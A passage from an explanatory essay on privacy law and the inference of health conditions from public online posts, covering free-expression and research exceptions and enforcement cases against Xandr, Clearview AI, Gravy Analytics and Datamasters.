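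I find this side more convincing about companies than about individual readers. The gardener who guesses her diagnosis has usually met her and would have to face her disapproval if he told anyone. The company makes the same guess about everyone on the forum to sell the answers. A law can regulate that without deciding how many posts someone can read before it becomes an intrusion.

### Free expression and research

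The free-expression argument is strongest in the United States, where courts treat much use of information as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing, because the law singled out particular speakers and content. A data broker could use that precedent against Washington's rule on selling health data, but it might not win. In 2021, an Illinois judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from public photos. The company argued that the First Amendment protected it, but the judge distinguished collecting the photos from extracting faceprints without consent. A court could make the same distinction between copying a post and inferring an illness from it.

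Journalists also need to infer facts that people haven't disclosed. A reporter might conclude from a president's cancelled trips and altered schedule that he is seriously ill. A strict ban on inferring health would prohibit this. The GDPR therefore requires member states to make exceptions for journalism and academic work where these are needed for free expression, but the exceptions differ between countries.

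Researchers have a similar complaint. Gulino and Petrucci scored nearly 470,000 posts from mental health forums, and they could not have asked every writer for consent. Studies that warn the public about inference also had to make inferences. Article 9 has an exception for scientific research with suitable safeguards, but only where EU or national law allows it. EDRi objects that the Omnibus would expand the definition of scientific research. A company could have an incentive to call its profiling research. Restricting the sale and use of inferences would leave more room for journalism and research than banning the inferences themselves, but enforcement would involve the harder task of finding out who is selling them.

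### Who has been punished

No regulator appears to have fined a company for using a language model to infer a diagnosis from public posts. The most similar cases involve other kinds of data.

On 12 October 2026, Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, fined the advertising company Xandr, a Microsoft subsidiary, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million). According to noyb's *Privacy win*, Xandr had processed data from the gay dating app Grindr, including information on users' sexual orientation, without a valid legal basis. The decision followed an investigation by the Norwegian Consumer Council (Kaldestad, 2026, *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint*). Xandr had three weeks to appeal the fine, which Chen (2026) calls a record penalty in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*. The groups that complained knew which company to name, unlike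 a person on a secret list, but the decision still came more than six years after their 2020 complaint.

Clearview is a closer match because it collected material from public web pages. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unlawful. A foreign company selling inferred diagnoses could make the same argument.

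In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission accused Gravy Analytics in 2024 of selling inferences about people's medical decisions, religion and politics, based on the locations of their phones. The company settled. Datamasters, a Texas firm, sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, a product very close to the one in the invented case. In January 2026, California's privacy agency fined the firm only $45,000, for failing to register as a data broker.

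In the pharmacy case, the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't stop member states from letting a company sue a rival for breaking data protection rules. Competitors may watch for violations more closely than regulators do. A data broker that pays people for their consent, for example, would have a good reason to find out how a rival gets its lists without paying.
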